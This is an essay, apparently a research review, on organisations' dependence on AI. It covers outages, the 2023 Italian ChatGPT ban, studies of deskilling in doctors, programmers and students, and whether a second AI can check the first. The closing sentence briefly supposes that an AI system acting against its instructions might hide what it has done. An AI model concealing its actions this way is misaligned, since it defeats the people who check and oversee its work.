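Naur assumed that the people who wrote a program had understood it. When AI writes the code, perhaps nobody ever understands it. Programmers have begun to call this lack of understanding comprehension debt, and Hindustan Times used the term in its report on a long outage at Microsoft in November 2026. The term describes a system that works until it fails in a new way, and then no single engineer understands enough of it to find the cause quickly.

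At Microsoft, healthy servers failed automated checks, their work moved to other servers, and those failed as well. The company announced a full recovery too early and was still restoring services fourteen hours into the outage. But it has not blamed AI-written code, and large systems failed this way long before AI could program, so the outage is not evidence for the worry about comprehension debt. The worry seems reasonable, but Hindustan Times relies mainly on executives of security, cloud and AI companies, who give opinions and no measurements.

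The people who commission a program at least know what they want it for, even if no person has ever understood the program itself. Naur's definition therefore goes a little too far in counting such a program as dead from its first day, however well it runs. One of the executives, Shailesh Dhuri, recommends making somebody accountable for each change an AI agent makes and keeping a record of architectural choices. A team that did this would have the reasons for its program even if nobody had read every line, which is more than many teams have for programs written entirely by people.

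### What AI models learn from examples

The techtrenches.dev essayist, who calls the coming loss "Fogbank for code", probably goes too far in writing that the knowledge of today's engineers will not transfer to the AI when they retire. A model learns from examples, and examples contain practices that nobody has put into words. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for instance, studied an AI assistant that apparently passed on the habits of a company's best customer-support agents to its newer ones. Naur denied that anyone could write down the programmer's sense of similarity as rules, but that doesn't exclude a model learning it from examples, much as an apprentice does.

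The result is a file of billions of numbers. It preserves the performance, but nobody can read it as a manual. People can learn from it only by asking the model for worked examples and explanations.

That could be a good way to learn while the model is available, but a company that has lost its AI has usually lost this way of learning too. If the company is retraining people because the model has started to give wrong answers, what the model teaches them may also be wrong. A small open-weight model on a laptop would help in both cases, provided it doesn't have the same fault. But no model can explain something it has no information about. If someone asked why the payroll program has a two-day delay, the model might suggest fraud prevention, which is plausible but would be wrong if the delay was there because the bank had asked for it.

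AI may also lead people to write more down. Steinmueller observes in *Economics of knowledge codification* that the boundary between tacit and codifiable knowledge moves as the technology of codification improves. An AI system can cheaply turn a recorded conversation with a retiring engineer into a draft manual, which weakens the economic reason for leaving know-how unwritten. Programming agents also do better with written instructions, so teams now write down conventions that colleagues used to pick up from each other, in files that people can read too. Somebody still has to check these documents against the work, which becomes harder as fewer people do the work themselves.

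### The decline of public questions and answers

Programmers used to write down a lot for strangers. On Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, a beginner could find the exact error message they were seeing, several proposed fixes and an argument about which was best. When a programmer asks an AI system the same question, the exchange stays private.

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs measured ChatGPT's early effect on Stack Overflow. They compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the others. Experienced users and beginners both posted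 less, and the quality of the remaining posts did not change, so the site was losing more than repetitive beginners' questions.

The fall continued, and by May 2025 the monthly number of questions was about as low as when the site was new, according to Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers. AI can't be the only cause, because the decline began years before ChatGPT and many users disliked the site's strict moderation. In 2024, Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen also found no similar drop in programmers' communities on Reddit, which people visit partly to socialize.

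The old forum answers are still online, so the immediate loss is small, but they will slowly go out of date as programming languages and tools change every year. The makers of these languages and tools will presumably keep publishing official manuals, since they want people and AI systems to use their products. The forums recorded what went wrong when people used a tool. That is closer to what an experienced programmer knows, and to what a beginner would need if the AI were gone, than a manual's explanation of how the tool should work.

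### Which work is easier to recover?

The comparison with factories is weakest where outsiders need the written rules for their own purposes, as with tax filing, bookkeeping or standard contracts. Someone will keep those rules current even if people no longer do the work, and an experienced accountant who is out of practice could probably use them to catch up fairly quickly. A beginner would still need to practice on real cases under supervision, and would have trouble finding a supervisor if everyone else was out of practice too.

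This difference between knowledge work and factory work applies only partly to software. A new team can relearn a widely used programming language from books and test its understanding on a computer within seconds, which no munitions worker can do. But how long the team would need to understand one bank's payment system depends on whether earlier programmers recorded why they built it as they did. The difference hardly applies to work that depends on knowing particular people and past events, such as running a long negotiation or managing a long-standing client's affairs, unless someone has kept unusually good notes.

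Some factory work is also easy to write down. A machinist can make a standard bolt from a drawing, because the drawing gives the dimensions and anyone can measure the result. A company can test its own records by asking a competent newcomer to use them to make a small change to the work, without AI. People discover what written instructions leave out only when they try to follow them, as Collins's physicists did when they tried to build the laser from the papers.

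## What happens when AI is cut off for hours, days or weeks?

Most interruptions to AI are short. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, a page that tracks failures through users' complaints, recorded 22 ChatGPT incidents in the twelve months to 3 September 2026. They averaged about an hour and added up to 22 and a half hours, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the year. This unofficial count includes some very small events, such as an August "outage" with 39 complaints. Providers maintain their own status pages, but Notebookcheck warns that these regularly lag behind what users are seeing.

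### Is AI failing more often?

Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted the days on which American users' complaints about an AI service exceeded ten times that service's normal daily number. The total for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot rose from six days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

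Much of the rise may reflect Claude's growing popularity. Claude had almost no complaints on Downdetector in early 2025, when few people used it. Its median daily complaints then rose about tenfold, from 285 in July 2025 to 2,830 in March 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η Ookla καταγράφει αύξηση στις διακοπές λειτουργίας των εφαρμογών AI* (2026). If Ookla calculated the normal number of complaints over the whole period, some of Claude's "major disruption days" may have been fairly ordinary days when it had many more users. Some were certainly real failures, and Ookla also mentions strained capacity and the release of new models.

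Complaints about ChatGPT, by contrast, fell from 2,157 on the median day in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, although it had the highest single peaks, with about 68,000 on 2 December 2025. Complaints are also a poor guide to what went wrong or for how long, since a user who cannot log in can't tell whether the model, the login page or a cloud company is at fault. AI services probably became less dependable over the year, though not by a factor of eight.

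### The failures of 3 September 2026

Switching to another provider was harder than usual on 3 September 2026, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, all began reporting trouble between 6.23 and 7.45 a.m. Pacific time. All three had declared the trouble fixed by 10.05, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its highest number in over a year, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Cursor also had problems, which it blamed on Grok and Claude.

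SpaceX said a failure at its Memphis computing centre had disrupted Grok, and it apologised to the companies that rent computing power from it. Anthropic is one of them, so a single failure may explain the trouble at both Grok and Claude. OpenAI blamed its own routing error, which began at about 7.43, more than an hour after Claude's problems did. Some users guessed that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. No company has confirmed this or published a full explanation.

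If the guess is right, a backup provider is most likely to fail when many customers need it at once. Ticong (2026) concluded in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching models does little to help when several services fail together. But Google never confirmed a full outage of Gemini, which had only minor trouble, so a company with Gemini in reserve could probably have carried on. Most other companies could have waited three hours. Companies with work that could not wait, such as answering customers on the telephone, would have needed people who could do it immediately.

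### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

The Microsoft outage of 12 and 13 November lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). It mainly affected email. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, lost some features that depended on email but largely remained available, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also kept running, but their connectors, which let a model read a customer's Microsoft mail and calendar, returned errors. A company can therefore lose the use of AI for a task even when the model itself is working.

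Microsoft traced the outage to a faulty fix that it began installing in July on its gateway servers, which direct traffic to its services. The fault had no visible effect for more than three months. Microsoft's tests had missed it because they used different traffic and mostly weaker machines, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). On 12 November, extra traffic from Teams reached the servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service, and the servers began to fail.

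Microsoft denied suspicions that AI-written code caused the outage, saying the cause had nothing to do with AI, and its later report also ruled out the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). This is the company's own account, but nobody has produced evidence against it.

Gongloff (2026), in *Microsoft discovers AI can’t keep the email going*, suggested that Microsoft may have lost the people who could have fixed the problem sooner, but conceded that nobody could say whether they would have helped. He wrote that Microsoft had sacrificed a third of its employees to AI, but the company had offered most of that third a buyout in October. They had until 9 December to decide, according to Hindustan Times, so most of them presumably still worked there during the outage.

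The timeline doesn't point to a shortage of understanding either. About three hours after the outage began, Microsoft's engineers had worked out that the problem was the number of missing servers, not a surge in traffic. They spent much of the remaining time on repairs, which meant taking each server out of service, restarting it, installing the correction, restarting it again and putting it back. Early on, the servers that came back collapsed again under the waiting traffic. More engineers might have sped this up a little.

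### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

Longer interruptions tend to have political or physical causes. In the first quarter of 2026, Uganda and Iran had prolonged internet blackouts, Cuba's electricity grid collapsed three times, and military action disrupted large cloud providers in the Middle East, according to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026). People in those places lost much more than AI, so their difficulties are weak evidence of how much they depended on it. Italy is a better case because in 2023 it lost access to one AI product and nothing else.

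On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Economists could measure the effect on programmers because GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, keeps a dated public record of work on open projects. They compared Italian programmers with programmers in similar countries before and after the ban, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

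The first estimate came in April 2023 from two economists at Monash University. Using hourly data on about 8,000 professional developers, they reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. They thought the developers had lost time looking for ways round the ban.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They recorded whether each user produced anything each day. The ban had no systematic effect on experienced developers, though over a slightly longer period they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and the quality of their work also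 improved. Because of them, the average likelihood for all Italian users rose by about 5%.

A yes-or-no measure can miss a large fall. If a developer normally saves changes ten times a day but only five times after the ban, the day still counts as productive. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried measures of quantity and got similar results, so the change of measure is probably not the main reason the 50% fall disappeared. They had also added many users who were not established professionals. Since they say the second paper supersedes the first, the 50% figure should carry little weight.

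*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over sixteen weeks, from eight weeks before it to four weeks after it. The study followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal and measured productivity by how often each one started a project, saved changes to code or submitted changes to a shared project. The ban reduced Italians' productivity by 6.4%, and their uptake of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, they did 9.6% more of what the study calls knowledge sharing, such as reviewing and discussing other people's code.

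The two studies disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners did better without ChatGPT, and suggested that they had been spending a long time correcting its faulty code. Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT increased beginners' output the most. Both could be right if beginners wasted less time on faulty code in the first few days without ChatGPT but missed its help over a month. But the studies also used different comparison countries and measures, and either could be mistaken.

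The ban was also a mild test. Some Italians got round it with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country, and it did not cover GitHub Copilot, a tool that completed programmers' lines of code. More importantly, ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so nobody in Italy could have forgotten how to program by leaving years of work to it. The studies therefore measure how much a 2023 chatbot added to the work of people who still had their skills.

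### Lost help and lost skill

People who lose an AI tool will normally get less done even if they have forgotten nothing. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that AI tools raised workers' productivity by 15 to 30% in field experiments. A worker who produces 30% more with AI would produce about 23% less when it fails, just by returning to the old level. Deskilling would show up as a fall below that level, so to detect it, researchers have to compare people's work during an outage with their work before they had AI.

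In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) made this comparison using data on 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company, some of whom got an AI assistant earlier than others. The assistant read each chat with a customer and suggested replies. It raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among the less experienced and less skilled. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who lacked it.

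During occasional outages, when the assistant offered no suggestions, the agents still solved more problems per hour than they had before they started using it. The gain was larger for agents who had used the assistant for longer, and especially for those who had followed its suggestions closely. The agents who relied on the assistant most seem to have learned the most from it, which is the opposite of deskilling.

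The result depends on how the agents used the AI. They decided whether to send, change or ignore each suggestion and remained responsible for the conversation, so in effect they practised all day with a good example in front of them. If the company had let the AI answer customers alone, the agents would not have had this practice, and the company would probably have employed fewer of them.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested much more experienced people in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. For METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, they recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own projects for five years on average. The programmers completed 246 real tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, so an outage of the AI tools of early 2025 would apparently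 have helped these programmers work faster.

The programmers didn't notice this. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They overestimated how much they would lose without AI, and people who had lost some of their skill might underestimate it. To find out how its staff would manage in an outage, a company should therefore have them do some work without AI and measure the result.

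METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers, and reported on it in February 2026. Tasks now took about 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial and about 4% less for new recruits, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because it had trouble finding people who would work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

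Those developers could presumably still have done the tasks, but people who avoid working without AI get no practice at it, so a reluctance that is harmless at first could leave them unable to do the work after some years. None of these studies covers a team that has left most of its programming to AI for that long. The Italians had a chatbot for four months, the support agents wrote or approved every message, and the developers in METR's first trial did half their tasks without AI.

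### Falling back on manual work

People have depended on other kinds of automation for much longer than on AI. When those systems failed, the outcome depended on who still knew the old way of working and whether they had the equipment and information to use it.

In March 2019 ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays, spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. The company refused to pay and switched many of its plants to manual operation. The BBC reported that long-retired workers came back to help run the machines at some plants, while other production lines stopped. The division that makes aluminium profiles for buildings and cars produced about half its usual output in the first days. A week after the attack it was producing 70 to 80% of its usual output, apart from one unit that had almost stopped. Norsk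 Hydro's retirees could help within days because the machines were still there and could still run by hand, whereas Raytheon's retirees had to train a new workforce.

On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of the systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The distributors had to operate parts of the network manually for months, because the hackers had also damaged the equipment that connected the breakers to the control rooms. Kim Zetter, who investigated the attack for Wired, pointed out that American workers might find it harder to restore power, since many American systems had no manual backup. Without one, even an engineer who knows how to close a breaker by hand can do little.

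Hospitals that lose their computers go back to paper. During the Microsoft outage, some NHS staff in Britain used paper patient records for a day, and hospitals cancelled some operations. The University of Vermont Medical Center lost its electronic records for about four weeks after a ransomware attack in October 2020. The New York Times reported that the hospital's cancer centre could treat only about one in four of its usual chemotherapy patients, and that staff were trying to reconstruct complicated treatment plans from memory. Staff still knew how to treat cancer, but their skill could not replace the missing details of what each patient had been getting.

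Working by hand was also slower and probably more dangerous. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023) that American hospitals treated 17 to 25% fewer patients in the first week of a ransomware attack. They also found that patients already in hospital when an attack began became more likely to die there.

In all these cases, somebody still had the skill. Some had learned the work before the machines arrived, like Norsk Hydro's retirees and the doctors who had trained on paper records and could show younger colleagues how to use them. The Ukrainian engineers could work the breakers themselves, and doctors use medical judgement every day, with or without a computer. The failed machines had mostly stored information, sent it to people or carried out people's commands.

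AI can take over the judgement as well, and then going back to paper helps much less. If an AI system has been reading a hospital's X-rays for fifteen years, staff can still print the images during an outage, but they need a radiologist to interpret them. The hospital might still have a few older radiologists who learned to do this before the system arrived. After another fifteen years, most of them would have retired, and the younger ones might never have learned how.

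The number of people matters too. Suppose an insurer once had ten employees assessing claims and now has two, who supervise an AI system that does the assessing. Even if these two are as skilled as ever, they can assess only a fifth of the claims when the AI fails. They could handle urgent claims first, such as one from a family whose house has burned down, and leave the rest until the service returns. That may be acceptable for a day or two, but after a month the insurer would have a very large backlog.

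### Failures shorter than relearning

Now suppose that both employees have forgotten how to assess a claim and would need four months to relearn it. If the AI fails for one day, they lose the whole day's work, and retraining is too slow to save any of it. An employee who could still work at half the old speed would save half a day's work.

The table shows what retraining would save in failures of different lengths, if the employees started immediately and could do nothing useful until the four months were over.

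| Length of the failure | Work lost without retraining | Work lost with retraining | Saved by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | One day | One day | Nothing |
| Four weeks | Four weeks | Four weeks | Nothing |
| Six months | Six months | Four months | Two months |
| Three years | Three years | Four months | Two years and eight months |

The third column is min(*D*, *T*), the shorter of the length of the failure and the relearning time, which is a term in the formula for the expected loss. A better manual that cut relearning from four months to two would not help in a four-week ban but would help a lot in a six-month failure.

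The AI failures of recent years all fall in the upper half of the table. A typical ChatGPT outage lasted an hour, and the one on 3 September lasted about three hours. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days, and Italians lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks. In most of these cases another model was available. Where none was, only people who already had the skill could have done the work. Stinger production, which took years to restart, is a poor guide to failures this short.

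People relearn skills more gradually than the table assumes. An employee who has forgotten how to assess claims might manage simple ones, such as a broken window, after a week, and need the full four months only for disputed injuries. In a four-week AI outage, employees could then resume part of the work before the AI returned. Gradual relearning helps most in jobs with many easy cases, and least in jobs where AI had already left people only the hard ones.

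Companies would also be slow to start retraining. Nobody knows on the first day of a failure whether it will last three hours or three months, so waiting is the obvious choice. Customers who believed Microsoft's premature announcement of a recovery in November would have had no reason to make other plans. If the insurer waits six weeks before retraining, its employees are ready after five and a half months instead of four, too late to help in a five-month failure.

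## What happens when AI keeps running but its output is unreliable?

An AI system that has begun to make mistakes still answers promptly and fluently, so its users keep using it until somebody spots an error. In an outage, users notice the problem because the AI stops answering.

Suppose the tax rules on roof repairs change in January, and an accounting firm's AI keeps applying the old ones. If an accountant notices in October, the firm has filed nine months of wrong returns. It could have switched to another model at any time, but nobody had a reason to. In the formula for the expected loss, the relearning time *T* starts only when somebody notices the failure, so the firm also bears the loss from the earlier months. Each of those months may cost the firm more than a month without AI, because a client can see that a return is missing but not that it is wrong. People therefore always need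 enough skill to notice errors, even when the AI is working well.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a model that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it performed poorly. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it rated the first as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Doctors can recognise a prediction that plainly contradicts a patient's condition, but routine use had not revealed how poorly the model performed overall. To find that out, researchers had to compare many predictions with what later happened, which a statistician can do without knowing how to treat sepsis.

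### Testing parts and testing answers

Factories face the same problem when a foreign supplier sends defective parts, but they can often solve it without knowing how to make the parts. A company that imports bolts can measure them and pull a few until they break. Testing a few is usually enough because one machine made the whole batch with the same settings, so the rest are likely to be similar.

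AI output varies much more than factory output. A lawyer who finds nothing wrong with 50 contracts written by AI has learned little about the next one if it contains an unusual clause. Even the overall error rate is hard to measure from a small sample. If 2% of the contracts contain a mistake, a random sample of 50 will contain no mistakes about 36% of the time.

Tests of physical parts also miss things, as the Fogbank team learned after removing an impurity that the material needed. A buyer can test only for properties somebody has thought to specify, and a good bolt is much easier to specify than good legal advice.

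### The cost of checking

Some AI output is easy to check because a machine can do it. If AI writes a program that converts dates from one format to another, a programmer can run it on a thousand dates with known answers. Mathematicians can check an AI's proof with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Nobody has to understand the proof, but somebody must confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. Somebody must also choose the right tests for a program. A new version of the payroll program could pass every test and still break the bank's two-day rule if nobody had written a test for that rule.

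Other output needs an expert to check it, but only briefly, although checking for what the AI has missed can take much longer. During a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel, an AI system can draw a box around a possible polyp, and the doctor can usually decide within seconds whether it is one. To check for polyps the AI has missed, the doctor has to examine the whole bowel as carefully as if there were no AI.

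Checking some work takes about as much skill as doing it. If an AI system finds no earlier court decision that would hurt a client's case, a lawyer who wants to be sure must search again. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that AI is most useful for exactly the tasks that have no easy check. Its example is a student who can recite the formal definition of a limit but can't use it, and so may struggle to judge an AI-written argument that relies on it. That overstates the case, since programmers find AI very useful for code that they can test, but the problem is real for research, complicated diagnoses and legal advice.

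People may also not realise they need to check. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave students and staff at a German university four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty and let them use ChatGPT. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, participants' belief that they had the right answer exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. This was a pilot with 21 to 36 people in each round and no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI made them overconfident.

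Some errors eventually come to light even if no one checks the AI's output. A tax authority may audit a return three years after a firm filed it, and by then the firm may have repeated the mistake for hundreds of clients.

### The calculator argument

The blogger carlolc argues in *No, AI won't deskill students* that losing a skill nobody needs is no loss. The example is long division, which few adults can still do confidently on paper, and hardly anyone regrets this. Students who rely on AI for a task it does badly will hand in bad work and get bad marks, which gives them a reason to learn the skill. They no longer need the skill if AI is reliably good at the task, and can spend the time learning something else.

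The blogger also answers the objection that people cannot judge work they couldn't have produced. A football coach may be a mediocre player, and a good editor may be unable to write a novel. Producing work is one way to learn to judge it, but teachers could instead have students judge the AI's work and correct them when they judge it badly. The blogger makes exceptions for skills people learn best when young and for emergencies that leave no time to learn. The blogger also concedes that a badly designed course may let students put off discovering that they lack a skill until it is too late.

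Much of this is right, and nobody needs to practise long division in case calculators fail. But calculators are almost never wrong, and users can often catch their own typing errors. Someone who wants 49 × 21 and sees 10,290 can tell that there is an extra zero, because 50 × 20 is only 1,000. Making that rough estimate is itself a skill, and Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, lists the ability to verify a calculation as "non-negotiable" in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*.

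AI often falls between carlolc's two cases. A system that gets 98 out of 100 tax returns right is good at the task, but somebody still has to find the two it got wrong. People may also check less carefully as errors become rarer, as the accountants at the Finnish firm did when they let mistakes go unnoticed. A more accurate tool therefore doesn't guarantee more accurate work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system makes errors in 10% of returns and its users catch nine in ten of them, so 1% of returns go out wrong. If a better system makes errors in only 2% but its bored users catch just one in five, 1.6% go out wrong. A large enough improvement in the AI would still outweigh any loss of attention.

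The other half of the argument, that bad AI pushes people to learn, assumes that somebody recognises bad work. A teacher can usually spot a student's bad work, but a client usually can't spot an accountant's, so the accountant may feel no pressure to learn until an audit.

The coach and the editor do show that judging is a separate skill from producing. But the coach has watched hundreds of matches and seen who won, so he has practiced with feedback. An employee who approves AI output all day gets plenty of practice but no feedback unless somebody who knows the right answer points out the mistakes. Checking also takes particular knowledge. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, when the only trial was in trained athletes. A reader who doesn't know that results from one group may not apply to another would see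 nothing wrong.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose such a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps, which they used only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

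Doctors must also find adenomas without help to catch the ones an AI system misses, so the result bears directly on checking. But this was not a randomised trial, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

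Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall in detection after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The later patients also included more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas. But even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before AI arrived. If AI helps as much as earlier trials suggest, it should have made up for much of any lost skill, so the patients or the working conditions may also have changed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, stayed about the same, but these were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

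*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell back to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first, so using AI had produced no lasting gain or loss in their skill.

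Both studies' results would fit a small loss of skill. In Norway, the odds that an experienced doctor found such a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before AI, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian count also left out the smallest polyps, so it could have missed a decline in doctors' ability to spot them. But *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another set of colonoscopy data, interprets those data as a sign that doctors learn from AI over time. Sánchez classes the Polish result as a signal, meaning a finding from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. That seems fair, and the true loss may well be smaller than six points.

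### Programmers learning with AI

The evidence is stronger for beginners, because researchers can randomly decide who gets AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

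The group with AI scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65% on the quiz. Four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. Four who repeatedly asked it to find faults in their code or confirm that it was right had the lowest average, 24%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the weakest may simply have asked for the most help.

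The trial was part of a research programme at Anthropic, which sells AI programming tools and so had no commercial reason to want this result. Its main limitation is that the quiz came straight after a single short session. The trial shows that programmers learned less about Trio, but it doesn't show that they lost any skill they already had.

### Later tests without AI

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 first-year students three tasks in the programming language C, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the tasks (89% against 69%) but lower on a recall test, both immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the students with ChatGPT had apparently learned less in the first place. The recall test covered what students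 remembered, including details of their own programs, but not whether they could find errors. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier experiment with beginners in Python, in which AI made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or after a week.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a larger trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with or without a tutor based on GPT-4. Those with the basic version did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary study. After AI became available, students retained less about the kinds of problem it could solve, as measured in supervised tests without AI. Because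 this study compares different periods, other changes in students or schools may have contributed.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) also reports a difference between asking AI for hints and asking for answers. In its second experiment, 585 adults solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that disappeared without warning before the last three. People who had used AI solved 71% of those three problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had it, an effect size of 0.20. The gap was larger in the first experiment, but the way that experiment excluded participants probably inflated it. Among AI users in the second experiment, those who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use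 the AI, and nobody lost money for a wrong answer or a skipped problem, so some of the fall may reflect effort more than ability.

AI can also improve a skill when people do the work and the AI comments on it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. This fits the finding that customer-support agents kept much of their improvement during outages, since they too wrote or approved every message themselves.

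None of these experiments directly measures the skill at issue. A direct test would let some people work with AI for months, then take it away, wait, and ask everyone to find errors in new work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews the existing studies and concludes that none replaces such a test. One month-long study comes closer. According to *Verification Learning Theory*, people's unaided accuracy in judging new claims fell over four weeks, although talking to an AI had improved their judgments while it was available. But the study had no comparison group, so accuracy may have fallen only because the later claims were harder. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) also notes that early studies do not establish a lasting decline after people stop using AI.

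### Can a second AI do the checking?

If people are losing the ability to check AI's work, or never acquiring it, a company could have a second AI system check the first. How well this works depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

Suppose an AI system makes 500 errors a year, and two AI checkers each miss 10% of them. If their misses are independent, so that one missing an error makes the other no more likely to miss it, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, and five errors get through. If both miss exactly the same errors, 50 get through and the second checker adds nothing. In general, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*), where *m* is the share each one misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses. If *m* is 10% and *r* is 0.5, both miss 5.5%, or about 28 errors.

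Two checks are most likely to miss errors independently when they use different methods or different information. If an AI system misreads a figure on an invoice, a simple program that compares the accounts with the bank statement will usually find the discrepancy. A second model from another company may also catch an error that only the first model makes.

But two models may have learned the same outdated tax rule from the same websites, or received the same ambiguous instruction. They may also lack the same fact, such as the reason for the payroll program's two-day delay. Running the same model twice is probably the weakest form of this check, because both runs share the same training. All this concerns ordinary mistakes, but a system that acts against its instructions might also try to hide what it has done.

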